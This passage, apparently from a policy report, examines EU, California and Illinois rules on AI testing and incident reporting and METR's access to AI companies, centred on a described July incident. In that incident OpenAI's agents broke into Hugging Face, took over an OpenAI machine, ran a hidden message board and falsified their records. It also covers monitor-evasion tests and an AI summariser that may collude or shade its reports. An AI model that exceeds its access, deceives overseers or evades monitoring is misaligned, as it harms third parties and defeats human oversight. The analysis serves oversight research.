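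The EU code of practice goes further on testing. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have done so. Meta declined and must show compliance another way. Under the code, evaluators should get adequate access, which may include a model's raw reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The code recommends at least 20 business days for testing, while Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A signatory may also skip outside evaluation if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, even though the evaluation is meant to test roughly that.

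One provision of the code directly addresses replication by requiring signatories to set a security goal that covers insider threats, including a model that copies out its own weights. But the goal concerns the developer's defences, and no score on a replication test triggers it. The public may not see the evidence, because signatories send their reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

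Only Illinois will require a yearly audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to whatever material the audit reasonably needs. The audit will check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily.

### When a company must report a breakout

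Reports of breakouts that did no harm would be the most useful for testing the argument that withholding tools and access keeps a model safe, since they show that a model can regain what was withheld before anyone is harmed. But the laws mostly define incidents by harm. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has begun to happen. The fourth is a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls.

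The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might fit that fourth kind, because agents falsified parts of their own records. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it realised that its agents were responsible, a report was due by 4 August. An internal team had seen signs by about 26 May that agents had reached the internet and were leaving one another messages. This probably didn't count as deception, because the agents had started their message board using a login that OpenAI had given them. A rule that covered any unauthorised connection, harmful or not, would have made a report due around 10 June, a month before the attack.

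All such deadlines also start at discovery. A company with poor monitoring discovers less and so has less to report, even though slow detection would undermine its safety case.

European law has a different gap. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products, while its rules for the most advanced developers concern the models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the European Commission has tried to close this gap through guidelines, which also count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The guidelines aren't binding, and their wording fits the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's own machines better than the break-in at Hugging Face, whose infrastructure isn't OpenAI's.

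Rules for models used only inside a company matter just as much, since most of the July attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The EU's AI Act exempts research models, so it may not have covered this one at all. California's quarterly summaries should cover the risk from such models, but they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and don't have to include any of the five indicators.

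Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The New York Times that he couldn't know for sure whether the July incident was unprecedented, because reporting is still voluntary. Federal law imposes no general duty to report, but reporting is not voluntary in California. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

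Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have instead pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, under an accord signed at the White House. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information on abilities, safeguards and incidents. The senators reached no agreement on what to do next.

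### METR's terms of access

Much of the outside evidence on leading models comes from METR, which can examine a company only if the company agrees. Its position was much weaker when it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. METR has said that nobody should regard that work as an audit, partly because it worked entirely under non-disclosure agreements.

The terms of the *Frontier Risk Report* were better in one important way, because the four companies had no right to approve the public version. METR acknowledges that any company could leave the exercise without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR contested relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that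 it considered both hard to defend and of little relevance, because it depends on good relations with companies.

The most serious of these weaknesses is that companies could withdraw without public disclosure. Any company that expected to look bad could have left, so nobody can tell whether the four that stayed were typical. Without that option, METR might have found no participants, and a report on four companies is more useful than no report. But in later rounds, publishing the list of companies that started would have little downside.

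Adversarial testing has produced even less public detail. David Rein spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some METR staff received even a redacted copy, according to METR (2026). Such findings describe how to evade a monitor, which is a good reason to keep them private. METR published more in May, and in October it announced the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR reports that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee also spent three weeks on that exercise and found several new weaknesses.

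### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July attack was shorter than either of those exercises. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their data came from 7 July onwards. The episode ran from 12 May to 20 July, so they had detailed records for about a tenth of it.

The limits on the review's scope matter more than the number of days. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, or whether its planned repairs would work. These questions bear most on whether a developer can notice a breakout in time and stop the next one. The review also excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the compromise was probably more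 important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging the incident's severity.

The original plan was for a two-day investigation. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this sample, and by the third visit OpenAI had given them another 1,196, with some overlap. Ajeya Cotra said that the team learned important things about how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to two days, the published account would have been substantially wrong or incomplete. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, covering the causes in training as well, could take weeks or months.

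They also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, even though about 5% of the attackers were instances of Sol. Sol overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft of one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. More worryingly, its summaries tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

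The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, did not have strong reason to fear sabotage this time but expects that to change. Using a model from another developer would reduce the risk of collusion but not remove it. Investigators could also plant known events in the transcripts and count how many the model misses or misdescribes, as in the tests for sandbagging.

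There is still a strong case that this was better than what came before. OpenAI gave outsiders more than 1,000 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, let them interview nine researchers and raised their usage limit for its models tenfold. OpenAI could redact the published account, but the investigators say it omits nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

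They also checked part of what they were given by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their sample accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. If OpenAI had left out a large group of agents, many of the messages would have had no matching agent in the transcripts. The check couldn't reveal messages missing from the copy of the board, which also came from OpenAI.

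So the account is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but weak evidence of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The investigators also admit they were under pressure because they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objects to companies having this much say. She points out that safety assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

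Outside evaluators' terms of access improved again in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company laptops and office space, and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can still demand narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

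Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, is also a business partner, and Anthropic pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

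### What outsiders still miss

Even with perfect access, evaluators would have no agreed standard to apply. METR reports time horizons, AISI reports success rates on its own tasks, and each developer defines dangerous abilities in its own words, so they can disagree about when a model has become able to obtain what it was denied. A shared standard could start with a simple threshold, such as any unauthorised internet connection that lasts longer than the developer's safety case allows. Regulators could apply it to every company without needing a benchmark.

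Measurements of unreleased models are rare. METR saw internal models at four companies in early 2026, and its autumn study of Anthropic covered three models that had finished training since July. Nobody has published a series of comparable measurements for any company, so outsiders can't track how an indicator changes from one internal model to the next.

Money alone won't produce more evaluators. When METR had about 35 employees, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the difficulty was finding talent, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. METR has since announced about $71 million in funding commitments. It measures time horizons, reviews companies' risk reports, investigates incidents and advises the EU, so a flaw in its methods could affect several sources of evidence that appear separate. Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. In 2026, attackers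 stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and they later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Results can also be out of date by the time they are published. The table shows how long METR took to publish its results, and how much time horizons would have grown in that time if they doubled every 131 days.

| Subject | Latest evidence | Published | Delay | Growth in time horizon |
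|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployments at four companies | 16 March | 19 May | 64 days | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 13 July | 26 August | 44 days | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's August Risk Report | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days | 1.8 times |
| Speed of research at Anthropic | Late October | 5 November | Under 3 weeks | At most 1.1 times |

The longest delay, almost four months, mattered most. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the public could read this, Anthropic had trained newer models. An early warning that late is of little use for deciding what to do about the model it concerns.

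A large assessment can appear within weeks of its last data, as the study of Anthropic's research speed did, at least when the company shares internal data with the evaluators and lets them interview its staff. Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking much of the study, but its main conclusion was published early enough to be useful. A company could let its evaluators publish a few agreed numbers immediately, such as a time horizon or how many hours it took to notice that a model had broken out of a test, and negotiate over the explanation afterwards. The same numbers would fit well in California's quarterly summaries, although a state official could still wait three months to see them.
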